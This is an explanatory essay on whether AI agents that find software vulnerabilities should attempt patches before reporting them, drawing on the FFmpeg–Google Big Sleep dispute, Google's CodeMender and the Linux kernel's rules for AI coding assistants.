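# Should AI agents that find software vulnerabilities have to attempt a patch before they report them?

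## How flaws are reported and fixed, and what a patch requirement would ask

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a software vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a system's security policy. An attacker might use one to read private data or take over a machine. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University unit that wrote the guide, has coordinated reports of vulnerabilities since 1988. Over the decades, most finders and software makers have settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw in confidence and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. That practice developed around people working at human speed. Vulnerability-finding agents, which are AI systems that search software for security flaws over many steps with little human direction, now find flaws faster than the people responsible can repair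 them.

One possible response is a patch requirement, a rule that whoever finds a flaw must try to write and test a patch before reporting or publishing the flaw. A patch is a change to a program's code that repairs a flaw. Finders mostly have no such duty today. Following a single flaw helps show what the rule would add, and whose time it would save or take up.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

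Suppose an agent is examining the code of an open-source library that opens image files. It suspects that a malformed file could make the library write past the end of the memory reserved for the picture. To test this, the agent produces a proof of concept, an input or program that shows the flaw is real, usually by making the software crash. In this case, the proof of concept would be a malformed image. The agent would normally open it in a test version of the library built with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports the error when the program misuses memory. Without a sanitizer, the library might keep running after the bad write and fail much later, or never visibly fail.

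A proof of concept is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide for maintainers and security researchers, asks finders to keep it secret until a fix is public. Finders therefore first report the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or group that makes the product, or to the maintainer, the person responsible for the software project. In open source, maintainers are often unpaid volunteers, and groups of one or two people write most of the code, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*. The foundation (OpenSSF) asks finders to name the affected versions and the faulty lines, explain the cause if they know it, and describe how to reproduce the problem. It also asks whether they can suggest a remedy, and tells them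 that patches are "always welcome".

Some projects are stricter about evidence. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* explains that developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, insist on a reproducer, which is a way to trigger the fault and confirm that it happens. Without one, they cannot consider a fix effective. This proof of concept supports the report and later serves as the first test of the patch.

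The maintainer then triages the report, working out whether it describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug, or intended behavior. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends acknowledging a report within a day or two, before triage begins. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that triage takes one to eight hours per report, and they describe AI tools that send a project dozens or hundreds of reports at once. At that rate, one person would need between half a working week and four full weeks to triage twenty reports, not counting the time to repair anything.

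If the flaw is real, the two sides agree on an embargo, a period during which they keep the flaw secret. Among the defaults OpenSSF has collected, a mailing list for Linux distributions allows an embargo of at most 14 days, CERT/CC 45, and Google's application security team 90.

Somebody has to write the patch during the embargo. In *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC assigns this job to the vendor, and the reporter only confirms that the patch works. A patch requirement would instead have the finder write the first draft, which is called a candidate patch until the maintainer accepts it.

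Candidate patches for the image library could differ a great deal in quality:

- One might check the picture's dimensions before reserving memory, so that the library always reserves enough. This is a semantically correct patch: it removes the cause of the flaw and keeps the program's intended behaviour.
- Another might reject files that look like the one in the proof of concept. This is crash suppression, which stops the reported crash and leaves its cause in place.
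- Another might refuse all large images, including the ones that users open every day. This causes a regression: something that worked before the patch no longer works after it. A new security flaw also counts as a regression.

All of these patches would pass the most obvious test, which is to open the malformed image again and see whether the program crashes. A rule that requires a "tested" patch therefore requires very little unless it also specifies which tests count.

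The maintainer still has to review any patch that arrives. OpenSSF advises projects to check the security of every contributed patch regardless of its source, since a contributor can introduce a new hole by accident or on purpose. Secrecy makes review harder because few people can look at a fix under embargo, so it may miss the real problem or cause damage elsewhere. OpenSSF also notes that private working copies on GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, lack access to a project's automatic tests. A patch from the finder therefore saves the maintainer some of the work of writing a fix, but not the work of reviewing it. Aniszczyk and colleagues think a draft patch is worth having even when the maintainer merges something else, because it shows exactly where the fault lies and can save hours. They base this on their judgement as experienced practitioners and report no measurements.

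The next step is to release the patch, usually together with public disclosure, which means publishing the flaw's existence or details to everyone. CNCF's *Handling vulnerability reports recipe card* (2026) recommends this timing to the cloud-software projects that CNCF hosts, so that all users get the patch when they learn they need it. Releasing the patch quietly and explaining it later would gain little, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. OpenSSF thinks withholding the details helps for a few days at most.

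Users are safe only after whoever runs the software installs the new version. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that businesses do not update fast enough even when fixes are ready. A patch requirement can shorten the time between the private report and the release, but it does not reduce the delay in installing the update.

### Two meanings of "before disclosure"

A rule that finders must attempt a patch "before disclosure" could be read in two ways, because security organizations define "disclosure" differently. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), uses the word for the whole process and, more narrowly, for informing any party about a flaw for the first time, which includes a private report. CERT/CC uses it for the release of information to a product's users and the public. Under the standard's narrower definition,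 the rule would stop an agent's operator from emailing the maintainer until the agent had tried to fix the flaw, while under CERT/CC's it would restrict only publication.

The argument for attempting a patch before the private report is that it would save time for maintainers, who face hours of triage once a report arrives. But it also delays the report, and while the agent works on a fix, the one person who could warn users or switch off the faulty feature doesn't know about the flaw. Current practice strongly favours speed. Under OpenSSF's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws the foundation finds in other people's software, it reports to maintainers immediately and starts a 90-day clock that day. How much harm a patch-first rule would do depends on how long the attempt lasts. An afternoon is short compared with 90 days, but an attempt with no time limit could hold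 back the report of a serious flaw for weeks, and the flaws that are hardest to fix would wait longest.

AI tools make it riskier to delay publishing a flaw, because different people running the same tools find the same flaws. The cyber agencies of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain warn in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may discover the flaw independently. Linux kernel developers go further and treat AI-found bugs as public from the start, for much the same reason, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. In a project with that policy, reporting and publication happen at nearly the same time, so requiring a patch before the report also means requiring one before publication.

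Where the embargo survives, requiring a patch before publication adds much less delay, because the maintainer already knows about the flaw and the finder can work on a fix during the embargo. But if the rule demanded an accepted fix rather than an attempt, a maintainer who never answered could keep the flaw secret forever. Deadlines exist to prevent this. OpenSSF recalls that many suppliers left their users exposed when they had no deadline. Its outbound policy allows publication 35 days after the report if the maintainers have not engaged, and generally after seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. OpenSSF also tells maintainers who cannot find a fix to publish anyway and document any workarounds, reasoning that users are better off knowing.

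CERT/CC acknowledges that a public warning that offers no course of action can give attackers the advantage until a fix arrives. It describes a long-running dispute in which vendors call publication without a patch irresponsible and finders say the same of slow repairs. A finder who supplies a serious candidate patch somewhat weakens both complaints. Overloaded maintainers would get most of the benefit from a patch that arrives with the private report, but holding back that report until a patch is ready also does the most harm. Any rule that requires an attempt at a patch before the private report therefore probably needs a time limit.

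### How strong the norm could be

The weakest form of the norm applies only to training. Developers would teach agents to repair flaws as well as find them, and reports would not have to include a fix. Maintainers would probably receive more patches, but they could not count on getting one.

Under a somewhat stronger norm, finders send a patch if they have one, which is close to the best current advice. Aniszczyk and colleagues ask for a proposed patch "wherever possible", with test cases that the project can keep to prevent the same fault from returning. Anthropic's disclosure programme also sends a patch when it has one. The weakness of this norm is that when a report comes without a patch, maintainers cannot tell whether the finder tried to write one.

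Requiring a tested attempt, with an honest statement if it fails, closes that gap in principle. The agent has to write a candidate patch and test it. If nothing works, it still reports the flaw and explains what it tried. A maintainer might learn something from a failed attempt, for instance that the obvious fix breaks another feature. But an agent can easily claim that it found no fix, so someone has to be able to check whether that is true.

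In its strongest form, a patch requirement means that a report is read only if it includes a working patch. Aniszczyk and colleagues suggest in their guide that projects consider requiring a proposed patch, and Akrites comes close to the strongest form. The Linux Foundation announced Akrites in June 2026 as a coalition that checks AI-found flaws and passes them to open-source maintainers. Its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, told Infosecurity Magazine that reporters who want its help "must submit a patch". Robinson also co-wrote the guide with Aniszczyk and Wheeler, so the guide and Akrites's rule are not independent endorsements. Unlike a two-person project, Akrites has its own engineers to validate the proof of concept, the tests and the suggested fix before a maintainer sees them.

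A strict condition would protect maintainers' time best, but it would also risk the worst failure, which is that a real, well-described flaw could go unread because its finder could not fix it. This is most likely for flaws in a program's design, which no small change can fix. The condition would also encourage crash suppression, because finders could get a report read by submitting the easiest patch that stops the crash, without fixing the underlying flaw.

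### Whom the rule could bind

A rule could bind the model's developer, the company that trains it. Only the developer can train the model to attempt patches, and doing so would affect every user of that model. It would not affect people who use other developers' models, including open models they run on their own hardware.

Most existing rules apply to the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and sends the report. A project can state its terms in a security policy and ignore reports that do not meet them. One argument for putting the duty on the operator is fairness. Agents cost money to run, and Aniszczyk and colleagues point out that most maintainers lack access to the tools that finders use. They think people with that access should use some of it for repairs. The argument is weaker for a hobbyist who happens to find one flaw and has no budget for fixing it.

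The rule can also go in instructions to the agent itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* sets out a procedure for AI assistants in which writing a fix is "not optional". Such an instruction takes almost no effort to publish, but it works only if the agent reads and follows it, and an operator who wants reports without fixes can tell the agent to ignore it.

Open-source developers had complained about AI-assisted reports since at least the spring of 2025. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its paid bug bounty because low-quality ones had overwhelmed the project. The reports then improved but kept coming. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the problem shifted from quality to volume in the spring of 2026. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". By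 August OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was receiving roughly 70 messages a month in its security inbox, up from about nine.

The shift from worthless reports to genuine ones changes the purpose of a patch requirement. Against worthless reports, it would mainly act as a filter, and almost any condition that takes effort to meet might do the same. When large numbers of reports are genuine, the requirement has to supply repairs, so the quality of the patches is decisive. This raises the questions of whether agents that find flaws can also fix them, whether their patches help maintainers or give them one more thing to check, and whether anyone can tell if a finder has complied.

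## The dispute between FFmpeg and Google over reports without patches

In the autumn of 2025, FFmpeg's developers, nearly all of them volunteers, publicly complained that Google was running an AI agent over their code and leaving them to fix whatever it found. FFmpeg is an open-source library that plays and converts audio and video, and Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC media player all rely on it. The dispute is relevant to whether AI agents should have to attempt a patch because the flaws were real, Google could afford to fix them, and the maintainers asked for patches.

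### What Google reported, and on what terms

Google's agent, Big Sleep, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, the company's team for finding serious flaws in widely used software. In early August 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found about 20 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including FFmpeg, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Paxton-Fear (2025), in *DevSecConflict*, puts the eventual number in FFmpeg at 13. Most of those in Google's public tracker were rated low or medium severity.

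The dispute began over a memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for LucasArts Smush, a video format that a few games used in the 1990s. FFmpeg's developers pointed out that the flaw concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. Google reported it on 20 August 2025, and FFmpeg fixed it two days later. The flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), appeared on 6 October and credits Big Sleep.

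The faulty code was recent, although the game is old and TechSpot described the flaw as deep in a decades-old codebase. Debian's *CVE-2025-59734* lists that Linux distribution's packages as unaffected because the faulty code entered FFmpeg after the versions Debian packaged, so people who installed FFmpeg from Debian never had the flaw.

Google made its reports under a policy called Reporting Transparency, which Project Zero began testing on 29 July 2025 and which also covers Big Sleep. According to Project Zero's announcement (Willis, 2025), Google publishes the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. It holds back technical details and any proof of concept. The maintainer has 90 days to release a fix. If the fix arrives in time, Google waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that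 users can install it. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline, though it may allow 14 extra days when a fix is nearly ready.

TechSpot made Google's policy sound harsher than it is by writing that researchers must disclose vulnerabilities within a week of discovery. At that point, Google announces only that a report exists. Paxton-Fear treats the 30 days as extra time for writing the patch, but they are meant for installing it.

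Google wanted the early notice to help companies that build products on other people's code, since these are often slow to pick up a fix that already exists. Willis conceded that the notice could bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no such companies depending on them, but a great many products contain FFmpeg. The policy hardly affected the game decoder flaw, because the fix was ready before the one-week notice was due and 88 days before the deadline. That flaw is therefore weak evidence of deadline pressure, and FFmpeg has a better complaint about the work that such reports create.

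### Who should do the repair

FFmpeg made its case mostly on X. On 17 October it posted that it took security extremely seriously but that volunteers write the fixes. Two weeks later it called Google's finding "CVE slop". *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025) quotes the project asking whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI over people's hobby code and expect volunteers to repair it. FFmpeg wanted Google to submit patches. The headline of Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* gave another option, which was for Google to fund the project or stop sending bugs.

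"Slop" was the wrong word for Big Sleep's findings, which Paxton-Fear accepts were genuine. The reports that led curl to end its bounty, by contrast, were often worthless. But genuine reports take time too. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate one to eight hours of triage per report, so 13 reports would take 13 to 104 hours before anyone started writing a fix. Google also benefits from the repairs, because it ships FFmpeg in its own products.

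In the longer term, security reports could also drive away the person who understands a library best, leaving nobody to repair the next flaw. Nick Wellnhofer maintained libxml2, a library that all the major browsers use, and spent hours on other people's security reports without pay. In 2025 Wellnhofer gave up the role, and singled out Project Zero's researchers for "breathing down the necks of volunteers". Patches would only partly have helped, because Wellnhofer was complaining largely about triage, which a maintainer has to do whether or not a report comes with a fix.

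This division of labour is much older than AI agents. Google staff began fuzzing FFmpeg around the start of 2012, feeding it masses of malformed files to see what crashed. Google (2014) counted 1,120 lines in FFmpeg's change history that credited its two researchers. The project's maintainer submitted the first of the fixes, and later rounds of fuzzing typically produced fewer crashes than earlier ones. So reports can help a lot when a maintainer has the time and the will to act on them.

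Google's defenders argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that someone with a similar tool may find it next. Google Project Zero (2019), in a policy document last updated in July 2025, says that attackers regularly find the flaws that researchers report, though it cannot tell how often. It also says that its staff let vendors choose the timing for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under deadlines, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time by July 2025, and Google had published 95 without a patch. These figures don't show what the same vendors would have done without a deadline, but one of them responded 40% faster over a seven-year period.

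Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard added that publishing information about vulnerabilities serves the public. Paxton-Fear similarly argues that a deadline protects users, who can stop using a product if nobody repairs it. They can do this without a patch from the finder, and a project can likewise isolate a rarely used component and delay the repair.

How well do volunteers cope with the deadlines? Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page tracks the team's own reports, while Big Sleep has a separate tracker. By 3 November 2026 the page showed these times from report to fix:

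| Recipient | Days to fix |
|---|---|
| FreeType, an open-source font library | 0 to 4 |
| Linux kernel | 7 to 31 |
| Apple | 20 to 73 |
| Samsung | 36 to 94 |

Six reports had passed their deadline without a fix. One had gone to Samsung, and the other five concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. In this small sample, open-source projects were faster than the large companies. The deadlines may still have burdened volunteers. A fix within a day might mean that the repair was easy or that somebody gave up an evening for it, and the page doesn't list the hours worked.

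Project Zero argues that publishing unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because turning one of its reports into a practical attack takes much more research. That argument is also dated, because agents now do some of this research. Google's repair agent CodeMender builds and runs exploits in a closed test environment to check whether a flaw is exploitable, according to *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026). If attackers have comparable tools, a published report is more useful to them than it was in 2019, though the same tools also make long embargoes riskier.

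Much of the dispute comes from confusing when to report a flaw with who should fix it. The risk that an attacker will find the same flaw is a good reason to tell the maintainer at once, but it doesn't determine who should write the fix. Google could report on the first day and send a patch a week later. Google also can't easily argue that finders have no responsibility for patches, since Project Zero says its researchers often suggest a source code patch directly and work with the maintainer on harder cases. FFmpeg was asking for something that Google's human researchers already did fairly often.

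Other finders say they lack the expertise to write a patch. FFmpeg's supporters reply that anyone can learn, as the hobbyist who added the game decoder did. This seems optimistic, because FFmpeg contains a lot of assembly language, a low-level code that its developers use for speed. Maintainers could easily spend longer checking an inexpert patch than they would spend writing a good one.

Maintainers could spend money on triage as well as repairs, so funding would help them in a way that patches don't. Mark Atwood recalled that when he worked at Amazon, he spent about a week a year explaining that FFmpeg was not a vendor and that the company had refused to help fund it. Funding has since increased. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes money that OpenSSF and its partner Alpha-Omega will manage, partly to move from finding flaws to deploying fixes.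 In October 2026, after a large share of websites had gone down, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued for more funding.

### Patches that a project may not want

If Google had used an AI agent to write the fixes, FFmpeg might have rejected them. Paxton-Fear names FFmpeg among many open-source projects that refuse AI-generated code. It is consistent to want patches and refuse AI-generated code, but together these positions mean that a company that finds flaws with AI has to write the fixes by hand, which is far more work.

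The main objection to machine-written patches is the work of reviewing them. An agent can produce a plausible fix in minutes, but a maintainer who knows the code must then work out whether it is right. Kilian and Ingram (2026), who work on open-source security at Google, accept in *From Finding to Fixing* that many projects have received large volumes of AI-generated patches that took more effort to triage and review than they were worth. A bad patch is arguably worse than none, because the maintainer has to diagnose both the flaw and the patch.

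A ban is difficult to apply, however. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn maintainers that any contributor may use AI and that nobody can be sure of recognising it. In April 2026, for example, FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for patches that fixed, among other things, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the fixes came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released. When someone asked why FFmpeg wasn't angry about sloppy AI contributions, it answered, "Because the patches appear to be written by humans."

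People at Anthropic may have written or heavily edited the patches, or the model's own patches may have been good enough to pass. Either way, FFmpeg was judging the code by how it read. A project that does this may care less about where a patch came from than its policy suggests, although some projects may ban such patches for reasons unrelated to quality.

The bans create a practical problem for a patch requirement. If an agent must send a patch with every report and the project refuses patches from agents, the operator has to break the project's policy, pay a person to write the fix, or leave the flaw unreported. The last option is the worst for users. A requirement to attempt a patch is easier to reconcile with the bans than a requirement to send one, since the agent could test a fix privately and use what it learned to explain the cause in words. Even that explanation may be unwelcome.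 Aniszczyk and colleagues note that some projects don't want AI-generated security analysis either, and they call refusal a "perfectly legitimate response" from people who offer their software without any promise of support.

### CodeMender and the reports that now carry patches

Google had an agent for writing patches before the dispute reached its height. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) presented the agent on 6 October 2025, more than three weeks before FFmpeg's "slop" post, so CodeMender was not a response to that post.

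CodeMender starts from a known flaw and looks for its cause, using a debugger, a tool for searching the source code, and programs that analyse the code with and without running it. In one of Google's examples, the crash report showed a write past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was elsewhere, in how the program kept track of nested XML elements while reading a file. A patch at the site of the crash might have stopped the crash and left the mistake in place. CodeMender traced the crash back to the mistake and changed only a few lines.

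The agent then checks its draft patch. It can fuzz the patched program, or run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. A second AI agent compares the two versions of the code for signs of a regression, and CodeMender revises the patch if the second agent finds any. When CodeMender launched, human researchers reviewed every patch before Google sent it to a project.

Popa and Flynn reported that in six months Google had upstreamed 72 security fixes, meaning that the fixes had gone into the projects' own code. Some of those projects had as many as 4.5 million lines. The figure counts only successes, so it gives no acceptance rate without the number of patches that Google submitted or that its reviewers rejected before submission. Poireault still cited 72 in July 2026, when Google began offering CodeMender to its cloud customers as a managed product.

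A week after that launch, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that has fuzzed open-source projects since 2016. OSS-Fuzz has found tens of thousands of bugs and used to leave maintainers to fix them. Now, when it finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, it passes the crash details to CodeMender and attaches a patch to the report if one is available. Kilian and Ingram say Google tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests. Google also checks each project's rules first, sends no patches where they restrict AI code, and lets any project opt out.

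This gives FFmpeg much of what it asked for, with some gaps. The arrangement covers flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds, but the announcement doesn't extend it to Big Sleep's reports. It also follows the weaker norm of sending a patch when there is one. A patch that merely suppresses the crash could pass all three tests if the project's own tests cover too little. CodeMender's search for the cause should catch some of these patches, and so should the Google engineers who currently review each patch. But Kilian and Ingram describe that human review as temporary, for the beta phase. They don't say how many patches maintainers have accepted, so it is hard to tell how much the reviewers are catching or what would happen without them.

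Like FFmpeg, Google has had trouble handling the reports it receives. In October 2026 it paused rewards in its own bug bounty for open-source software because its staff could not keep up with automated reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026).

### What OpenSSF asks of finders

OpenSSF sided with FFmpeg on the main point in its May 2026 guide, written with CNCF. Aniszczyk and colleagues write, "Fixes are more important than findings", and argue that large volumes of reports without a proof of concept and a proposed patch take value away from a project. This is too strong as a general claim, given how much FFmpeg gained from Google's fuzzing, but it is more convincing about large volumes, which are the passage's subject. A project that would struggle with a hundred good reports without patches may still benefit from ten.

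According to the guide, finders should also learn a project's reporting rules before they send anything, say clearly whether and how they used AI, and expect the project to disagree about severity. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that AI tools exaggerate severity, because an outsider doesn't know how people use and configure the software. For example, few people play Rebel Assault II, which suggests that the flaw in the game's decoder is a low priority. But the risk also depends on whether a program built on FFmpeg would open a file in the game's format if someone sent it one, and a finder who can describe the flaw precisely may have little idea whether it would.

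Finders can also sort their findings before reporting them. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. That still left maintainers an average of 16.5 reports per project to assess, though checked reports should take less time than raw ones.

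## The Linux kernel's rule that an AI assistant must write a fix

The clearest patch requirement now in force is in *AI Coding Assistants*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation for AI tools and the people who use them. The kernel's developers wrote instructions for the agent itself, whereas FFmpeg's developers had to complain to the company behind the agent. The rule covers every bug an assistant finds, including the many unrelated to security.

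### What an assistant has to do

An assistant that finds and fixes bugs must follow at least these nine steps:

1. Read all of the kernel's process documentation, and not just fragments found by keyword search.
2. Record the exact version of the code and locate the bug.
3. Try to write a reproducer, unless the bug is trivial, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real.
4. Write a fix.
5. Build the fix and test it, either with the reproducer or by repeating the whole analysis. Drop any fix that doesn't work and try another. The fix must add no build warnings and must pass the kernel's automatic patch checker.
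6. Save the working fix with a message that explains the problem and the solution and names the earlier change that introduced the bug.
7. Look up the responsible maintainers and mailing lists with the kernel's own script.
8. Admit what it could not do, such as building or testing the fix or producing a reproducer.
9. Use the kernel's threat model to decide whether the bug is a vulnerability, then hand everything to a person for review. The assistant must never send anything itself.

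The kernel developers instruct AI assistants to write a fix and add, "This part is not optional". They reason that an assistant able to find a bug can also fix it, "except in a few very rare cases". They also expect better fixes from the session that found the bug, because the model can still draw on its earlier reasoning.

It's unclear what an assistant should do in the rare cases where it can't find a working fix. If one fix fails, it must try another, with no limit on time or attempts. The list of failures it should admit includes being unable to test a fix, but not having no fix at all. Taken literally, the rule could keep an assistant working on a hard flaw indefinitely without the maintainer knowing about it. The assistant also decides only at the end whether the bug is a vulnerability, so it doesn't report a dangerous flaw any sooner than a harmless one. In practice, the person running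 the assistant can stop it and send what it has. The instruction to admit failures suggests that the developers would accept an honest partial report, but the rule probably needs a time limit.

The required tests are fairly light. A fix passes if the reproducer no longer triggers the bug, so a patch that only suppresses the crash can pass. When there is no reproducer, the assistant may repeat its analysis instead, so the same model writes and checks the fix. None of the nine steps includes running the kernel's existing tests, so reviewers have to catch most regressions.

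A person must take responsibility for the patch. Only a human can add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and that person must review everything the AI wrote. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand what they submit and be able to defend it. Even then, maintainers can ask for extra testing, give the patch a lower priority or reject it.

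The published procedure lists no author or date, but earlier versions of the page show that it was added in the second half of 2026. In early July, Christian Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that the tag identifying AI-assisted patches be shortened so that it no longer recorded which model was used. At that point, the Linux kernel documentation had no steps for finding and fixing bugs. A later version contained both the procedure and the shortened tag.

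The kernel has since dropped the tag. Posch (2026) reported the change on 15 October in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, although a day later Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described it as a proposal. Apart from the tag, the steps are the same in both versions, and both require a fix.

### The earlier request to human reporters

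The kernel's developers asked people who used AI assistants for fixes before writing rules for the assistants themselves. The private security list received two or three reports a week in about 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026, according to Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer cited in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. That is roughly a 12- to 35-fold increase. Most of the reports were solid, so filtering out bad ones would not have solved the problem.

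The security team was also spending much of its effort asking reporters for patches. Most were willing to supply one but hadn't known it would help. In early April, Tarreau (2026) proposed telling reporters that the team helps developers with fixes but doesn't always write them. A first draft of requirements for AI-assisted reports followed on 26 April.

On 3 May, Tarreau (2026) posted revised requirements in *Documentation* that are worded more softly than the later procedure. Under them, reporters should write briefly in plain text, leave out speculation about what an attacker might do, and test the reproducer thoroughly. The requirements also include the line "Please ask your tool to propose a fix", and reporters are expected to test that fix before reporting the problem. Reporters who disregard these points risk being ignored.

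That warning makes the softer text stricter in one respect, because it covers the fix along with everything else. The procedure for assistants requires a fix, but its only explicit warning about ignored reports is for those without a reproducer.

Tarreau also allowed for fixes that nobody can test because they depend on rare hardware or nearly extinct network protocols. In those cases, the bug is probably not a security bug. This is a sensible way to save maintainers' time, since few people would be exposed, though a rare device can still matter a lot to the people who depend on it.

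Reviewers accepted the text with little argument. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, replied "Nice addition!" the day after the first draft (Kroah-Hartman 2026, in *Documentation*). Leon Romanovsky reviewed a later version. On 12 May, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, raised only a small point about linking to the new threat model (Corbet 2026, in *Documentation*). None of the three objected to asking for a tested fix.

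The text went into Linux 7.1 within days. In the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'docs-7.1-fixes'*, Corbet said the reason for the hurry was "the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it.

Torvalds drew attention to the new text on 17 May, in the message where he called the security list almost unmanageable. He complained mainly about duplicate reports, because maintainers were spending their time directing reporters to fixes that were already weeks old. In a passage quoted on Slashdot, he wrote that the private list made this worse because reporters couldn't see each other's reports. He told anyone who wanted to add value to "create a patch too".

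A patch alone wouldn't prevent duplicates. Three people who find the same bug could each send a different fix, leaving maintainers with three patches to compare. Reporters can avoid some of this duplication only if they can see what others have already sent, which is one reason the kernel project began handling these bugs in public.

Whether a reporter must propose a fix still depends on how they found the bug. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* that, under the guide as revised in November, a proposed fix is welcome but optional in an ordinary report. People reporting AI-assisted findings are expected to test both the reproducer and the proposed patch. It seems fair to ask more of someone whose tool can draft a fix in minutes. But the stricter rule also gives reporters a reason to hide that they used AI, and maintainers would often struggle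 to tell.

### Why the kernel treats AI-found bugs as public

On 6 May, Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. He argued that if one person can find a bug with more or less standard AI tools, others can too, so there is no secret to protect. Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true" and wanted to allow for cases where a skilled or lucky user might get a tool to find something that nobody else would. But the list had recently received up to three reports of the same issue within two days, and most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

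Kroah-Hartman sided with Torvalds. In a message that Tarreau answered on 8 May, Kroah-Hartman argued that the kernel's normal public workflow copes well with bugs, "especially when it comes with a fix". The mention of a fix connects the two policies. If a bug becomes public as soon as somebody reports it, a candidate patch lets maintainers start reviewing a repair straight away. Without a patch, the report would publicise a flaw that nobody had begun to fix.

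Under the current procedure, the reporter posts the fix to the public mailing lists with a description that leaves out how an attacker could exploit the bug. The reporter sends the report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public patch.

Posting a patch in public also gets it more testing. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that several parts of the kernel run automatic tests on posted fixes before anyone merges them, and that an automated reviewer called Sashiko examines them too. A private fix misses these checks at first and has to go to the lists later anyway. This is a strong practical argument for posting publicly, since the nine steps require so little testing.

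The main objection is that a public patch shows attackers where to look. Joshua Peisach made a version of this objection in the May discussion, arguing that a bug anyone could find in theory may be known to very few people in practice, and that announcing it brings it to a much larger audience. Anyone who reads the proposed change can see which code was wrong, even if the message includes little about the consequences. Users remain exposed until maintainers review the patch, distributions package it and administrators install it.

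Tarreau replied that the list had received about one duplicate a day in the previous week. Tarreau had also asked a locally run model to search all the kernel's networking code for one class of bug, and it had found, without any hint, a flaw that others had recently published. Tarreau argued that criminals were probably already using such bugs, but that withholding the reproducer would at least slow down unskilled attackers.

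The local test is good evidence that finding some of these bugs takes no special resources. The duplicate count is harder to interpret. If reports were still arriving at the March rate of five to ten a day, one duplicate a day would mean that only 10% to 20% of reports were duplicates, and most AI-found bugs would have had only one known finder. But attackers don't report what they find, so the true rate of rediscovery must be higher than the list can show. Even so, these numbers don't fully support the revised guide's description of AI-found bugs as ones that "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers".

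Greg Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, suggested that a bug somebody finds with a small model on a Mac Mini is likely to be found again soon, but one that Anthropic spends tens of thousands of dollars on computation to find may not be. The kernel's rule doesn't make this distinction. Dahlman was replying to Jeremy Stanley (2026), who had been tempted to assume in the same discussion that embargoes were pointless for any AI-found flaw, partly because he worried that AI companies train on their users' conversations and so spread the findings. Dahlman answered that embargoes on the lists in question last at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a new model.

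Torvalds's original argument was about standard tools, so it fits Dahlman's cheap case much better than the expensive one, but the published rule covers both. The difference between the two cases may shrink quickly as cheap models become able to find what expensive ones could find a few months earlier.

How much users lose also depends on how long the bug would otherwise stay private. The kernel normally keeps an issue private for no more than seven days, while Google allows 90. Without secrecy, the kernel's users therefore lose about a week of protection at most, if nobody else has found the bug. That week could still be valuable to distributions preparing an update for a serious flaw. Users of a project that needs months to produce a fix would lose far more, and copying the kernel's policy there without the kernel's reviewers and speed would be a mistake.

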